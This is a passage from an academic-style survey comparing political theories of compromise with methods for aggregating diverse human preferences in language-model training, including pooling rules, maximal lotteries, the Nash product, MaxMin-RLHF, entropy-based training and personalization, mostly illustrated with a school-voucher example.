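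Participants in the trial also had to say whether a statement captured their view, a more demanding test than whether they agreed with it. Almost anyone can agree that abortion is a difficult subject, but few would say that this sentence captures their view of it. Fish and colleagues had each statement express a whole viewpoint for a similar reason. They expected that if each statement covered only one aspect and several could represent the same person, the list would fill up with "vague, inoffensive statements".

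## What political theorists say is lost in compromise

A list of several statements works only if nobody has to act on all of them at once. A legislature can pass only one law on school vouchers, so the two camps must either compromise or try to defeat each other. Political theorists have long argued about what people lose when they compromise.

### Giving something up

In *Constructive Conflict*, the management theorist Mary Parker Follett (1925) distinguished three ways of dealing with conflict. In domination, one side wins. In compromise, each side gives up part of what it wants so they can carry on. In integration, the two sides find a solution that gives both what they want. In her example, Follett was in a small room in a Harvard library with another reader who wanted the window open, while she wanted it shut. They opened a window in the empty room next door. This satisfied both of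 them, because the other reader only wanted more air and Follett only wanted to keep the north wind off her. Opening the first window halfway would have been a compromise, with less air for the other reader and some wind for Follett.

Follett thought compromises don't last, because people who have given up part of what they want will later try to get the rest. She also thought bargaining encourages people to hide their real aims. In a wage dispute in Massachusetts, where the lowest-paid women earned $8 or $9 a week, two of their representatives demanded a minimum of $22.40, which left the employers with no idea what the women thought they ought to earn. Follett proposed bringing the real issue into the open and breaking each side's demand into parts.

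Integration might work for vouchers if supporters mainly want a way out of a bad local school and opponents mainly want public money to stay in public schools. Letting pupils transfer to any public school would then satisfy both. But it would not help parents who want the state to pay for a religious education, which is exactly what some opponents reject. Follett claimed only that people could "often" integrate.

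In *Valuing Compromise for the Common Good*, Gutmann and Thompson (2013) warn against holding out for agreements that require no one to give anything up. They criticize politicians who promise "common ground" and refuse to say "compromise", but the argument applies equally to anyone waiting for integration. Americans broadly agree that the tax system needs reform, but that agreement ends as soon as legislators have to choose specific terms. Meanwhile, the existing system stays in place, even if everybody dislikes it.

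### Splitting a principle

In *Law's Empire*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objects to a different kind of settlement, which he calls a *checkerboard statute*. *Dworkin and Legal Pragmatism* (Westmoreland, 1991) describes his example, in which a community evenly divided over abortion passes a law that forbids it only to women born in odd-numbered years. Dworkin concedes that the law is fair to both camps because it reflects the division of opinion, and that each camp should expect fewer injustices from it than from a complete victory for the other side.

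Most people would still reject such a law. Dworkin argues that this is because a state needs *integrity*, which means that one coherent set of principles must justify all its laws. The state could defend the half of the statute that permits abortion only by appealing to a principle that it rejects in the other half.

Dworkin allows some compromises about justice. Besson (2003), in *Four Arguments Against Compromising Justice Internally*, quotes his demand that the compromise be "external, not internal". People may bargain over which scheme of justice to adopt, but that scheme has to make sense as a whole. Besson's example is an inheritance tax in a society where some people stress the freedom to use one's property and others stress equality. A moderate rate gives weight to both principles and applies them to everyone in the same way. Besson calls this an integrative compromise and credits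 Follett with the idea. The tax falls short of Follett's own standard, though, because heirs still lose some money and egalitarians still see large fortunes pass down.

The income limit on vouchers could pass Dworkin's test, because its defenders can argue that public money should go to families who otherwise have no choice of school. No comparable principle justifies giving vouchers only to children born in odd-numbered years.

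Westmoreland agrees that the abortion statute is wrong but doubts that integrity is needed to explain why. Dworkin's claim that the statute is compatible with justice assumes that justice means minimizing the total number of injustices. On that view, a state should convict an innocent person whenever doing so would prevent more injustices elsewhere. If justice instead means protecting each individual, the statute is unjust without any appeal to integrity. If a state did aim only to minimize injustices, the statute would follow from that single principle and so wouldn't violate integrity.

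### Advocates and adversaries

A settlement can be coherent and still leave people ignorant of the arguments behind it. John Stuart Mill (1859), in *Of the Liberty of Thought and Discussion*, argued that someone who knows only one side of a question doesn't properly understand even that side. He thought people need to hear opposing arguments "from persons who actually believe them", not just from their own teachers, who present them along with refutations.

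Mill also thought that opposed opinions often hold different parts of the truth. In the eighteenth century, educated people admired modern civilization, and Rousseau attacked it. Mill thought the prevailing opinion was closer to the truth, but that Rousseau saw what it had missed, such as the value of a simple life and the damage done by the hypocrisies of polite society. He credited the shock of Rousseau's one-sided attack with forcing people to rebuild their opinions.

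Mill doesn't object to middle positions. He says that truth in practical matters is largely a matter of combining opposites, but that very few people are impartial enough to do this alone, and the rest have to get there by fighting. His argument counts most heavily against the balanced voucher answer that Stray and colleagues tested, which gives each side one short paragraph. A reader of that answer gets only a summary of the other side's view, from a writer committed to neither side.

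Part of the best reply to Mill comes from Mill himself. He welcomed growing agreement on true opinions, but he wanted teachers to find a substitute for the opponents who had disappeared, such as the strongest case a skilful devil's advocate could invent. A language model that argued at full length for each side in turn might serve this purpose, whether or not it believes anything. Training on the ratings of people who prefer short, even-handed summaries would make a model less likely to argue this way.

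Chantal Mouffe (2000), in *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism*, is more suspicious of agreement itself. She argues against theorists such as Jürgen Habermas, who hope that free and equal discussion can produce a rational consensus. In her view, no neutral reasoning can settle a conflict of values, so any consensus reflects who held power when people reached it and always excludes someone. She thinks democracy should turn enemies into *adversaries*, who fight each other's ideas but accept each other's right to defend them. She accepts that compromises are part of politics, but regards them as "temporary respites in an ongoing confrontation".

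Mouffe warns that too much stress on consensus makes people apathetic or drives their passions into conflicts that democracy can't manage. Her example is Europe around 2000, where extreme-right parties were gaining ground and many other voters had become cynical. She may be right, but those parties could also have gained for other reasons, such as unemployment or immigration, and she doesn't separate these causes.

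She also accepts that democracy needs some consensus, at least on liberty and equality, even though people interpret both differently. Adversaries also need common rules for their fight. Her remaining objection is to agreements that look as if reason had produced them and nobody had lost. A machine-written group statement could partly address this by recording who still disagreed and why.

### Rotten compromises

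In *Indecent Compromise, Decent Peace*, the philosopher Avishai Margalit (2006) asks which agreements people should refuse even for the sake of peace. He calls a compromise *rotten* if it establishes or maintains a political order based on systematic cruelty and humiliation, where humiliation means treating people as if they weren't human. The victims usually have no part in the agreement.

One of Margalit's test cases is the United States Constitution. To form the union, its framers protected the import of slaves until 1808 and required states to hand back people who had escaped. Margalit asks whether the framers could believe in good faith that the union would help to end slavery within a generation. He sets that deadline because he holds that nobody may sacrifice one generation for the next. He concludes that the clause protecting imports for twenty years was at the limit of what this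 test allows.

The Munich agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France let Germany take part of Czechoslovakia, was rotten for a different reason. It was signed with Hitler, and Nazism rejected the idea of a shared humanity on which morality depends. Margalit thinks a democratic German government could have made the same territorial demand with a flawed but respectable moral argument.

The line is less sharp than it first appears. Margalit starts by saying that people should avoid rotten compromises come what may, then calls this an overstatement and allows them when they prevent much worse cruelty and humiliation. A Commonweal review of his later book finds his treatment of different regimes ambiguous, since he considers a compromise with Stalin more acceptable than one with Hitler. Wherever the line falls, it permits nearly all ordinary bargaining, including any likely deal on vouchers.

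### What compromise makes possible

Gutmann and Thompson (2010) defend what they call the *classic compromise*, in which every side gives up something valuable to its opponents but still improves on the status quo. They give the US tax reform of 1986 as an example. Democrats wanted to close loopholes for the wealthy, and Republicans wanted lower rates. The law cut the top rate from 50% to 28% and removed $30 billion a year in deductions, after which the wealthy paid a larger share of income tax than before. It violated principles on both sides but was the most comprehensive tax reform in modern American history.

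That law was specific. Gutmann and Thompson also quote the two chairmen of a commission on the federal budget, who found that more members supported the proposal as it became tougher, because each could see the others making sacrifices. Common ground loses support as it becomes more specific, since every added term gives somebody a reason to object. For example, "Every child deserves a good school" is common ground, while school vouchers for families below a stated income are a compromise. Critics who call both bland are objecting to vagueness in the first and to a middle position in the second, and the defence of compromise answers only the second objection.

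Some theorists also defend compromise as a form of respect. Margalit says that a side strong enough to win may still make concessions to show that it recognizes the other side's claim as legitimate. Besson likewise sees a readiness to accommodate others as one way of respecting people who disagree reasonably, though she considers internal compromises such as the checkerboard at most second best. People can accept these arguments and still argue for their own principles. Gutmann and Thompson want citizens and candidates to press their principles hard in campaigns and social movements, and want elected officials to compromise once they have to govern. Mill and Mouffe could accept much of Gutmann and Thompson's position.

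Gutmann and Thompson cite survey evidence that Americans are less open to compromise on issues they consider more important. Training on average reward favors a compromise only if the camps rate it above the average of the two extremes. They are therefore more likely to do so on minor issues than on the issues that divide them most.

### Compromises and pools compared

None of these theorists discusses pooling probabilities, so the comparison that follows is an analogy they don't make, and it fails in several places.

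Splitting the difference resembles the logarithmic pool. Margalit illustrates splitting the difference with the biblical story of Abraham buying a burial site from Ephron. He supposes the site was worth 450 silver shekels to Abraham and 200 to Ephron, so the halfway price would have been 325. If Abraham's proposals centred on 200 and Ephron's on 450, with equally wide bell curves, an evenly weighted logarithmic pool would also centre on 325. The two men actually settled at 400. The pool would centre there if Ephron had 80% of the weight, so the weights act like bargaining power. A linear pool would instead produce proposals near 200 some of the time and near 450 the rest.

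Pooling resembles compromise less when the choices aren't points on a line. Bargaining involves concessions, whereas a logarithmic pool favours whatever its members already share. If two models both often compare time to a river, pooling them makes that comparison dominant. This involves no concession, so the result is closer to common ground than to a classic compromise.

Pooling also doesn't distinguish compromises from platitudes. Suppose each voucher camp says in 10% of its answers that every child deserves a good school, and in 1% proposes a detailed income limit. The platitude is ten times as likely as the proposal in both policies, and this ratio stays the same in either pool. In the plain product it rises to a hundred. Politicians in a negotiation can agree on terms that none of them would have suggested beforehand. Gutmann and Thompson remark that nobody could have predicted the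 final shape of the 2010 health care law.

A checkerboard resembles the linear pool. If supporters and opponents each have half the weight, a chatbot argues for vouchers to half its users and against them to the other half. Which argument a user gets depends on chance, much as treatment depends on birth year in Dworkin's example. A developer who presented both arguments as the model's own view would be speaking with two voices in the way Dworkin describes. But Westmoreland's reply also applies. If each answer is labeled as one side's case, a single principle, such as representing opinions in proportion to their support, justifies both.

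The stakes also differ, because the abortion statute denies some women something it allows others, while a user who gets the case against vouchers can ask again. But many people ask only once, and even someone who asks three times has a 25% chance of hearing the same side every time. A linear pool therefore continues to present the arguments of Mill's opposing advocates, but it doesn't ensure that any particular reader hears both.

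Neither pool has an equivalent of integration, which depends on an answer that hardly anyone has thought of. Suppose each of the two readers in the library suggests opening the window halfway 10% of the time and opening the window next door 0.1% of the time. Both pools will make the half-open window a hundred times as likely as the better solution, however much the readers disagree about everything else. If all members give an answer zero probability, neither pool can produce it.

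Ratings can do better, because people can recognize a good solution that they wouldn't have found themselves. Suppose both readers give the suggestion of opening the window next door a reward of 1, and every other option has an average reward of 0.5. If a model initially makes this suggestion in one of every thousand answers, training on the average reward would raise that to 13% of answers at β = 0.1 and almost all of them at β = 0.02. Combining preferences would then favour an inventive answer over a bland one. But the raters have to see the suggestion first, and candidate answers written by one model are often too similar to include it. A system that drafts new text from people's opinions is more likely to produce such a suggestion. For example, the Habermas Machine proposed other ways of raising turnout to a group divided over compulsory voting.

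### Who has to share an answer

Follett and the other reader shared a room, and a tax law applies to a whole country, so those disagreements had to be settled. Two people who ask a chatbot about vouchers don't have to share an answer, because it can give one a forceful case for vouchers and the other a forceful case against them. No deadlock keeps a bad status quo in place, so Gutmann and Thompson's main reason for compromise doesn't apply. The same is true of poems and metaphors. When training gives everyone the same moderate essay or the same river metaphor, users lose what critics of compromise say it sacrifices, without getting the benefit its defenders promise.

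How far a model should adapt to each user is a separate question. Mill would have worried about readers who hear only their own side, and some decisions about a model also have to be the same, or nearly the same, for everyone.

A developer often has to choose a default answer without knowing anything about the person asking. The people Stray and colleagues surveyed liked balanced answers only slightly less than answers favoring their own side, and much more than answers favoring the other side. By this measure, a balanced answer is the safer choice for an unknown user. It is harder to defend when the user has asked for the best case for one side.

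Some tasks produce a single result for a group. A committee that uses a model to draft its joint statement needs one text, and an AI agent that spends a shared budget can't spend the same money twice. The arguments for compromise apply in full to these tasks because the people involved share a decision.

Refusal rules are a third case. Suppose people disagree about whether a model should explain how to make a certain poison, and the developer uses a linear pool that gives refusing 90% of the weight, so the model refuses 90% of the time. Someone who asks ten times has a 65% chance of getting the instructions at least once. The rule also treats people who make the same request differently for no reason, which is Dworkin's complaint. A workable rule has to be the same for everybody, perhaps a compromise that allows general facts about toxicity but not recipes.

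Margalit's warning also applies to such rules, because the people an answer could harm may not be among its raters. If every rater approves of an answer that helps someone abuse a third person, no choice of weights or pooling rule will reflect the victim's objection, so the developer has to set a limit on such answers separately.

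## Ways of combining preferences that keep more variety

When people don't have to share an answer, a developer can use rules that let the model keep giving several different answers. Such rules can leave both voucher camps better or worse off, depending on how much they value the income limit. Suppose supporters give a reward of 1 to vouchers for every family and 0 to no vouchers, opponents do the reverse, and both give m to the income limit. If m is 0.6, both camps prefer the income limit to a coin toss between the extremes, but if m is 0.4, both prefer the coin toss.

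### Answering with one policy at a time

The simplest way to keep variety is to train one policy per camp and pick one at random for each request, which is a linear pool. With equal camps and a small β, each extreme appears in about half of the answers regardless of m, and each camp gets an average reward of 0.5. Both camps do better than they would with the income limit when m = 0.4, but when m = 0.6, keeping the variety lowers each camp's average reward by 0.1.

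Developers seldom know which camp a rater belongs to. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to build such a mixture from anonymous votes. The method fits several weighted reward functions, and the set is called *pairwise calibrated* if it reproduces how people split on every pair of answers. If 70% of people prefer one answer to another, reward functions with 70% of the total weight must score it higher. The calibration error is the average squared gap between the share of people and the share of weight. A separate policy is then trained on each reward function, and the system picks a policy at random according to the weights.

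A few reward functions are enough to closely match a population's preferences, for the same reason that a small opinion poll can describe a large country. If a developer could copy the preferences of k randomly chosen people, their estimate of p, the share of the population that prefers the first of two answers, would have an expected squared error of p(1 − p)/k. This is at most 1/(4k), so ten people would keep it to 0.025 or less.

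Finding a perfectly calibrated set of reward functions is computationally intractable in general, so Halpern and colleagues add them one at a time, training each on the errors that remain. In tests on four datasets, two to four reward models were enough to beat the best possible score for a single reward function that always picks a winner. On a pair that splits 60–40, for example, such a function has an error of at least 0.16, while two functions with weights of 60% and 40% could have no error. The reward models also ranked new answers differently from one another. But the researchers didn't train language models on these rewards, so the experiment doesn't show how varied the final answers would be.

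A mixture that matches how people split on every pair may also fail to match their first choices. The equal voucher camps split 50–50 on every pair, and two reward functions that copy the camps reproduce this. So does a second set, in which one function ranks the income limit first, vouchers for every family second and no vouchers last, and the other reverses that order. A system built on the second set would propose the income limit half the time, though it is nobody's favourite, and would almost never propose vouchers for every family. Developers can't distinguish the two sets using comparisons of pairs. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that developers would need richer data, such as rankings of several answers.

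The main objection to any such mixture is that some users get an answer they strongly reject. Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer can remove reward functions that disagree unusually often with the population, with only a limited loss of calibration. But a reward function can disagree with most people without being harmful. If 90% of people hold one ranking and 10% hold the reverse, the minority's reward function disagrees with a randomly chosen person 90% of the time, compared with 10% for the majority's. Removing it as an outlier would add only 0.01 to the calibration error but leave the minority completely unrepresented. The researchers also say that on highly contested issues, a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than drawing a policy at random.

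### Maximal lotteries

A *maximal lottery* is a voting rule that can also give several answers a share of the probability. Let M(x, y) be the share of people who prefer x to y minus the share who prefer y to x. A lottery p is maximal if, for every other lottery q,

Σ p(x) q(y) M(x, y) ≥ 0

A randomly chosen person is at least as likely to prefer the answer drawn from p as the one drawn from q. At least one such lottery always exists.

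For the equal voucher camps, every M is zero, so every lottery is maximal and the rule doesn't favor any of them at either value of m. If supporters outnumber opponents 55 to 45, vouchers for every family win each contest and get all the probability. If 20% of the population are centrists and the rest split evenly, the income limit gets all the probability. The rule therefore keeps variety only when majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose 40% of people rank three answers A, B, C, 35% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The maximal lottery gives A, B and C probabilities of 50%, 20% and 30%, so even in a cycle the probabilities don't match the shares of first choices.

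Weak alternatives don't distort the result of a maximal lottery. With the reward fitted to pooled comparisons, adding a badly run version of the income limit made the income limit win instead of the majority's favourite. A maximal lottery would pick the majority's favourite with or without the extra answer. However, training is harder. Slocum and colleagues note that methods designed for circular preferences need complex setups with several learning agents.

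### Multiplying welfare instead of policies

Multiplication can protect variety if a developer multiplies people's expected rewards rather than their policies. This is the *Nash product*, from John Nash's theory of bargaining. The rule measures each person's reward from what that person would get without an agreement, then picks the lottery that maximizes

Π (expected reward of person i)^wᵢ

Suppose both voucher camps value failing to agree at 0. The exponents in the Nash product are equal, so leaving them out doesn't change the ranking. The even lottery between the extremes then scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The compromise, an income limit, scores 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 when m = 0.6 and 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 when m = 0.4. The Nash product is therefore higher for the compromise when both camps prefer it to the lottery, and higher for the lottery when they don't.

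It also responds to the sizes of the camps without handing everything to the larger one. If supporters make up a share s of the population and the extremes are the only options, the best probability a for vouchers for every family maximizes

s ln a + (1 − s) ln(1 − a)

and the solution is a = s. A two-thirds majority gets its way two-thirds of the time. At m = 0.4 the income limit plays no part in this division. At m = 0.6 it does, and the best lottery proposes it in five answers out of six and vouchers for every family in the sixth. Supporters then average 0.67, the same as under the two-thirds to one-third lottery, and opponents average 0.50 instead of 0.33.

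The logarithmic pool scores each answer by the logarithm of its probability under each member's policy, so one member can veto an answer. The Nash product instead averages each member's reward over all the answers before taking the logarithm, so members can accept answers they dislike as long as they get enough of the ones they want.

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant has built a wider theory, *geometric rationality*, on this idea. He asks people to choose as if they didn't know who they would turn out to be, taking an ordinary average over chance events but a geometric average over the people they might be. One attraction is that nobody gains influence by feeling or reporting everything ten times as strongly, because multiplying a person's rewards by ten multiplies every option's score by the same factor. Under average reward, that person could dominate.

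The rule is instead sensitive to the zero point, the reward a camp could secure without any agreement. Suppose supporters are two-thirds of the population, m is 0.4, and opponents have a zero point of 0.25. The rule then counts only what opponents get above 0.25, and the best division moves from two-thirds and one-third to an even split. A camp therefore has a reason to overstate its zero point. Ratings of answers don't measure the zero point, and it is unclear what "no agreement" would mean for the users of a chatbot.

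Garrabrant also accepts that his theory breaks independence, a standard axiom of rational choice. Under this axiom, if someone prefers one option to another, adding the same chance of a third outcome to both should not reverse that preference. In his example, a married couple would choose Boston, which the husband prefers, over Atlanta, which the wife prefers. They then learn of an 80% chance of a job in California, which the husband wants even more, and decide to move to Atlanta if the job falls through. Garrabrant regards the switch as fair. Critics can appeal to a 1950s theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which shows that a group that respects unanimous preferences and obeys the standard axioms must maximize a weighted sum of its members' utilities. A group that insists on fair lotteries therefore can't also behave like a single rational person.

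A more practical difficulty with chatbots is that a voucher supporter who asks a single question and gets the case against vouchers gains nothing from the better answers that other supporters receive. By contrast, the couple share one life, so a good outcome for the husband in one case can make up for a bad one in another. If a developer took the logarithm of the reward from each answer before averaging, this would rule out any lottery that could produce an answer worth 0, and the income limit would win at both values of m. The Nash product protects variety only if people care about their side's share of all the answers, or ask enough questions for their own good and bad answers to even out.

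### Protecting the worst-off group

A rule designed to protect minorities can also favour middle-ground outputs. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) train a model to maximize the average reward of the worst-off group, minus the usual KL penalty. They first sort people into groups by repeatedly assigning each person to the reward model that best explains that person's choices and then refitting the models. Each training update then aims to raise the reward of the group that currently has the lowest.

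With the voucher camps, the worst-off camp gets 0.5 from the even lottery and m from the income limit, so the method selects the income limit at m = 0.6 and the lottery at m = 0.4. Its ideal policy is still a logarithmic pool of the groups' policies, but the weights depend on which group is worst off rather than on group size. These two camps always have equal weights, so with a uniform start and β = 0.1 the income limit gets 58% at m = 0.6 and 16% at m = 0.4, the same as when training on the average reward of equal camps.

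The table compares the rules without a KL penalty. Each entry gives three percentages, first for vouchers for every family, then for the income limit, then for no vouchers.

| Rule | Equal camps, m = 0.6 | Equal camps, m = 0.4 | Two-thirds supporters, m = 0.6 | Two-thirds supporters, m = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0 / 100 / 0 | Extremes tie | 100 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 |
| Lottery over favourites | 50 / 0 / 50 | 50 / 0 / 50 | 67 / 0 / 33 | 67 / 0 / 33 |
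| Maximal lottery | All tie | All tie | 100 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 |
| Nash product | 0 / 100 / 0 | 50 / 0 / 50 | 17 / 83 / 0 | 67 / 0 / 33 |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 0 / 100 / 0 | 50 / 0 / 50 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 50 / 0 / 50 |

The last row would be the same if supporters made up 99% of the population. The method ignores group size by design, but this means a tiny group can move everybody to the income limit. The method also requires the absolute level of each group's rewards, which comparisons don't provide.

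Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method on film reviews written by GPT-2. Eighty percent of their simulated raters wanted positive reviews, and the other 20% wanted short ones. A model trained on a single reward wrote positive but long reviews, while the MaxMin model wrote short, positive ones. This conflict was easy to settle because neither group cared about the other's criterion.

They also trained a larger model, Tulu2-7B, for pairs of simulated groups with different tastes. GPT-4 then compared its answers with the original model's, judging by each group's preferences. Across three datasets, the MaxMin model won 57% of comparisons for each group. When the larger group had ten times as many raters as the smaller, a model trained on a single reward won 55% for the larger group and 45% for the smaller. With equal numbers from each group, it won 55% and 53%, so most of the smaller group's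 loss came from being outnumbered in the data. None of these tests measured how varied the answers were.

### Paying for entropy separately

Soft Preference Learning, the method that Slocum and colleagues propose, splits the KL penalty into two terms with separate settings. It maximizes

average reward + α · H(π) − β · H(π, π₀), where H(π, π₀) = −Σ π(y) ln π₀(y)

The α term rewards entropy and the β term penalizes answers that the starting policy finds unlikely. Setting α equal to β gives back ordinary RLHF or DPO. In general, the ideal policy is

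π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(β/α) · exp(r(y)/α)

When two answers start out equally likely and 80% of raters prefer one, a policy trained on a fitted reward with α = 1 no longer gives that answer almost every time. It gives it 80% of the time, matching the raters' split.

The entropy term pushes towards an even spread over all the answers, including any that nobody wants. With the average rewards of the two equal voucher camps and a uniform start, raising α from 0.1 to 1 lowers the income limit's share from 58% to 36% at m = 0.6, but raises it from 16% to 31% at m = 0.4, where both camps prefer the coin toss to the income limit.

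This also suggests why too much entropy harms quality. The exponent β/α flattens the starting policy. Suppose two sentences have equal rewards, but one is 1,000 times less likely than the other under the starting model. With β at 0.1, it becomes only 32 times less likely at α = 0.2, and half as likely at α = 1. If the reward model fails to penalize some kind of bad text, the trained model would then produce a lot of it. Slocum and colleagues found that quality fell before α reached 1 and that intermediate settings worked best. They suggest another possible reason, that amplifying the majority helps remove random errors from the ratings.

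The chat experiments used a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and compared three measures of variety with three of quality. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off between variety and quality than DPO with a raised temperature in all nine combinations, and beat every sampling method tested in six. An ordinary temperature setting works token by token, and raising it soon produces nonsense words. The ratio α/β acts like a temperature on whole answers, so it keeps them in the same order of probability.

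Variety also helped with hard mathematics problems when the model had many attempts. On the hardest school problems, Soft Preference Learning beat standard DPO by 10% with 128 attempts each, and matched DPO's result with only 84. On easy and medium problems, standard DPO did best. The more varied models were worse when they had only one attempt, which makes them a worse choice for a developer who wants a single reliable answer.

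### Training models to differ

Other methods reward variety directly. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) introduces MoDA, which gives one model six numbered roles through plain instructions such as "You are role 3". Each role answers the same prompt, and a reward model scores the six answers. An answer also earns a bonus for its distance in meaning from the nearest of the other five, but only if its quality passes a threshold set by the original model's answers to that prompt. Without this condition, a model could earn the bonus by writing something strange and irrelevant.

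The title refers to a test in which the trained model named 40 different shades of blue in 100 answers, compared with 18 for the original Qwen3-8B. Across four sets of creative and scientific prompts, the average distance between answers rose from 0.16 to 0.42, and the effective number of answers rose from 2.0 to 3.9. Without the roles, average accuracy on seven standard tests also rose from 62.9% to 73.2%, though more than four-fifths of that gain came from two multiple-choice tests.

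Quality fell on some tasks, by about 0.2 points for scientific hypotheses and 0.3 for proposed research papers. When the model reasoned before answering, the distance between answers rose much further, to 0.70, but quality on NoveltyBench, a test of open-ended requests, fell from 4.90 to 3.39. In one example, the request was for a well-received book that often appears on lists of the best. The original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times out of six. The six roles named six different books, but four of the titles contained "Night" or "Midnight", and a reader might doubt that all four often appear on such lists.

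In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) address supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which Olmo 3's Think models lost most of their variety. During the first stage of training, they put short tags before passages of text, giving details such as the topic, the location and the people involved, so the model learns to predict a wide range of tags. During fine-tuning, the model learns to write good answers that fit given tags, but it is not trained to predict the tags themselves. When a user asks for a story, the model first samples tags and then writes a story to match.

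For a model with 2.5 billion parameters, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the entropy of story features such as genre and location from 8.56 to 6.88. With the tags, it fell only to 8.30, which avoided about 85% of the drop. Average accuracy on standard tests was almost the same with tags (62.3%) as without (62.4%). The gain was smaller in models with 0.6 and 1 billion parameters, and most of it disappeared when the researchers added tags only during fine-tuning. A developer would therefore have to train a new base model to get the full benefit.

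Unlike Verbalized Sampling, both methods change the model itself, but neither uses information about how people disagree. MoDA's bonus would reward six arguments for vouchers if they differed enough in wording and content, even if half the users opposed vouchers.

### A different answer for each user

If the system knows who is asking, personalization gives each voucher camp a reward of 1 at any value of m, which no shared answer can do. If it guesses a user's camp correctly with probability c and gives the guessed camp's favourite answer, the expected reward is c. At m = 0.6, the system has to be right more than 60% of the time to beat the income limit. At m = 0.4, it only has to do better than chance.

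Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that training on pooled ratings serves an average user who may not exist. If 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% want careful caveats, a model trained on their pooled ratings learns to be direct and doesn't give the other 40% the caveats they want. The mismatches add up for someone who is in the minority on length, formality and technical detail at once. Gârbacea reports that personalized models do 15% to 30% better than ordinary ones on LaMP, a benchmark of tasks tailored to individual users.

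This argument is strong when the differences are of style. An expert loses nothing when a beginner gets a longer explanation, and many disagreements in existing rating data concern length and layout. The risks are greater on political questions. Gârbacea acknowledges that a system that learns what a person believes could keep confirming it, so the person never sees a reason to change their mind. Recommendation systems raise the same worry, but a chatbot also summarizes and interprets the material it selects. It could also shift people's preferences towards whatever suits the company that runs it.

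Gârbacea proposes *bounded personalization*, in which tone, length and level of difficulty can vary freely, but facts and safety rules stay the same for everyone. Value-laden topics fall in between. On these, the system should let users see and correct what it has inferred about them, and still show them opposing views. This is sensible, but it leaves the voucher question largely open, since the proposal doesn't specify how much of the other side's case a voucher supporter should see. Halpern and colleagues instead offer a small number of policies, each shared by many people, partly to avoid echo chambers.

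Not personalizing models also carries a risk. Gârbacea cites a study by Abdulhai and colleagues in which extensive use of language models was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that stayed neutral on a contested question. If that result generalizes, shared models can make their users' writing more noncommittal. The study doesn't show that pooled ratings are the cause, because a company's rules on political topics, for example, could also lead a model to encourage neutral essays.

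### Several positions in one answer

A model can also set out several positions and let the reader choose. Halpern and colleagues suggest getting an answer from every policy in the ensemble and presenting them side by side. They recommend this for advice, policy discussions and brainstorming. In the voucher case, each reader would see their own camp's argument, the opposing one and perhaps the income limit.

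Whether such a survey is bland depends on what "bland" means. It doesn't take a middle position, but it can look extremely narrow by the usual measures, which count variety between answers and not within them. A model that always gives the same two-sided survey has zero entropy, while one that tosses a coin between two one-sided essays has an entropy of 0.69 nats, even though only the survey shows every reader both arguments.

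The main risk is that the survey will be generic. Training on ratings like those that Stray and colleagues collected could easily make short, balanced answers like theirs the default. A better survey would include what each policy costs, which families would gain or lose, and what evidence would count against each view. It would also have to be longer, because three positions in 300 words get 100 words each, which is too little for the kind of advocacy that Mill wanted readers to hear.

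Besides being long, an answer that surveys many views is a poor response to someone who has asked for a decision, a poem or the best case for one side. Giving each view equal space can also mislead when the views have very unequal support or evidence. Halpern and colleagues warn that even an apparently neutral answer can contain a hidden slant. Saying how many people hold each view would help with unequal support, but it wouldn't show which view is right.

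Somebody also has to decide which positions belong on the list. If a single model writes all of them, they may be as alike as the four secular replies to a grieving user. Telling the model to speak for a particular group doesn't reliably fix this. Halpern and colleagues cite evidence that models given such instructions often produce inconsistent or stereotyped versions of the group's views. They therefore propose separately trained policies, but haven't yet tested whether readers would recognize their own views in the result.
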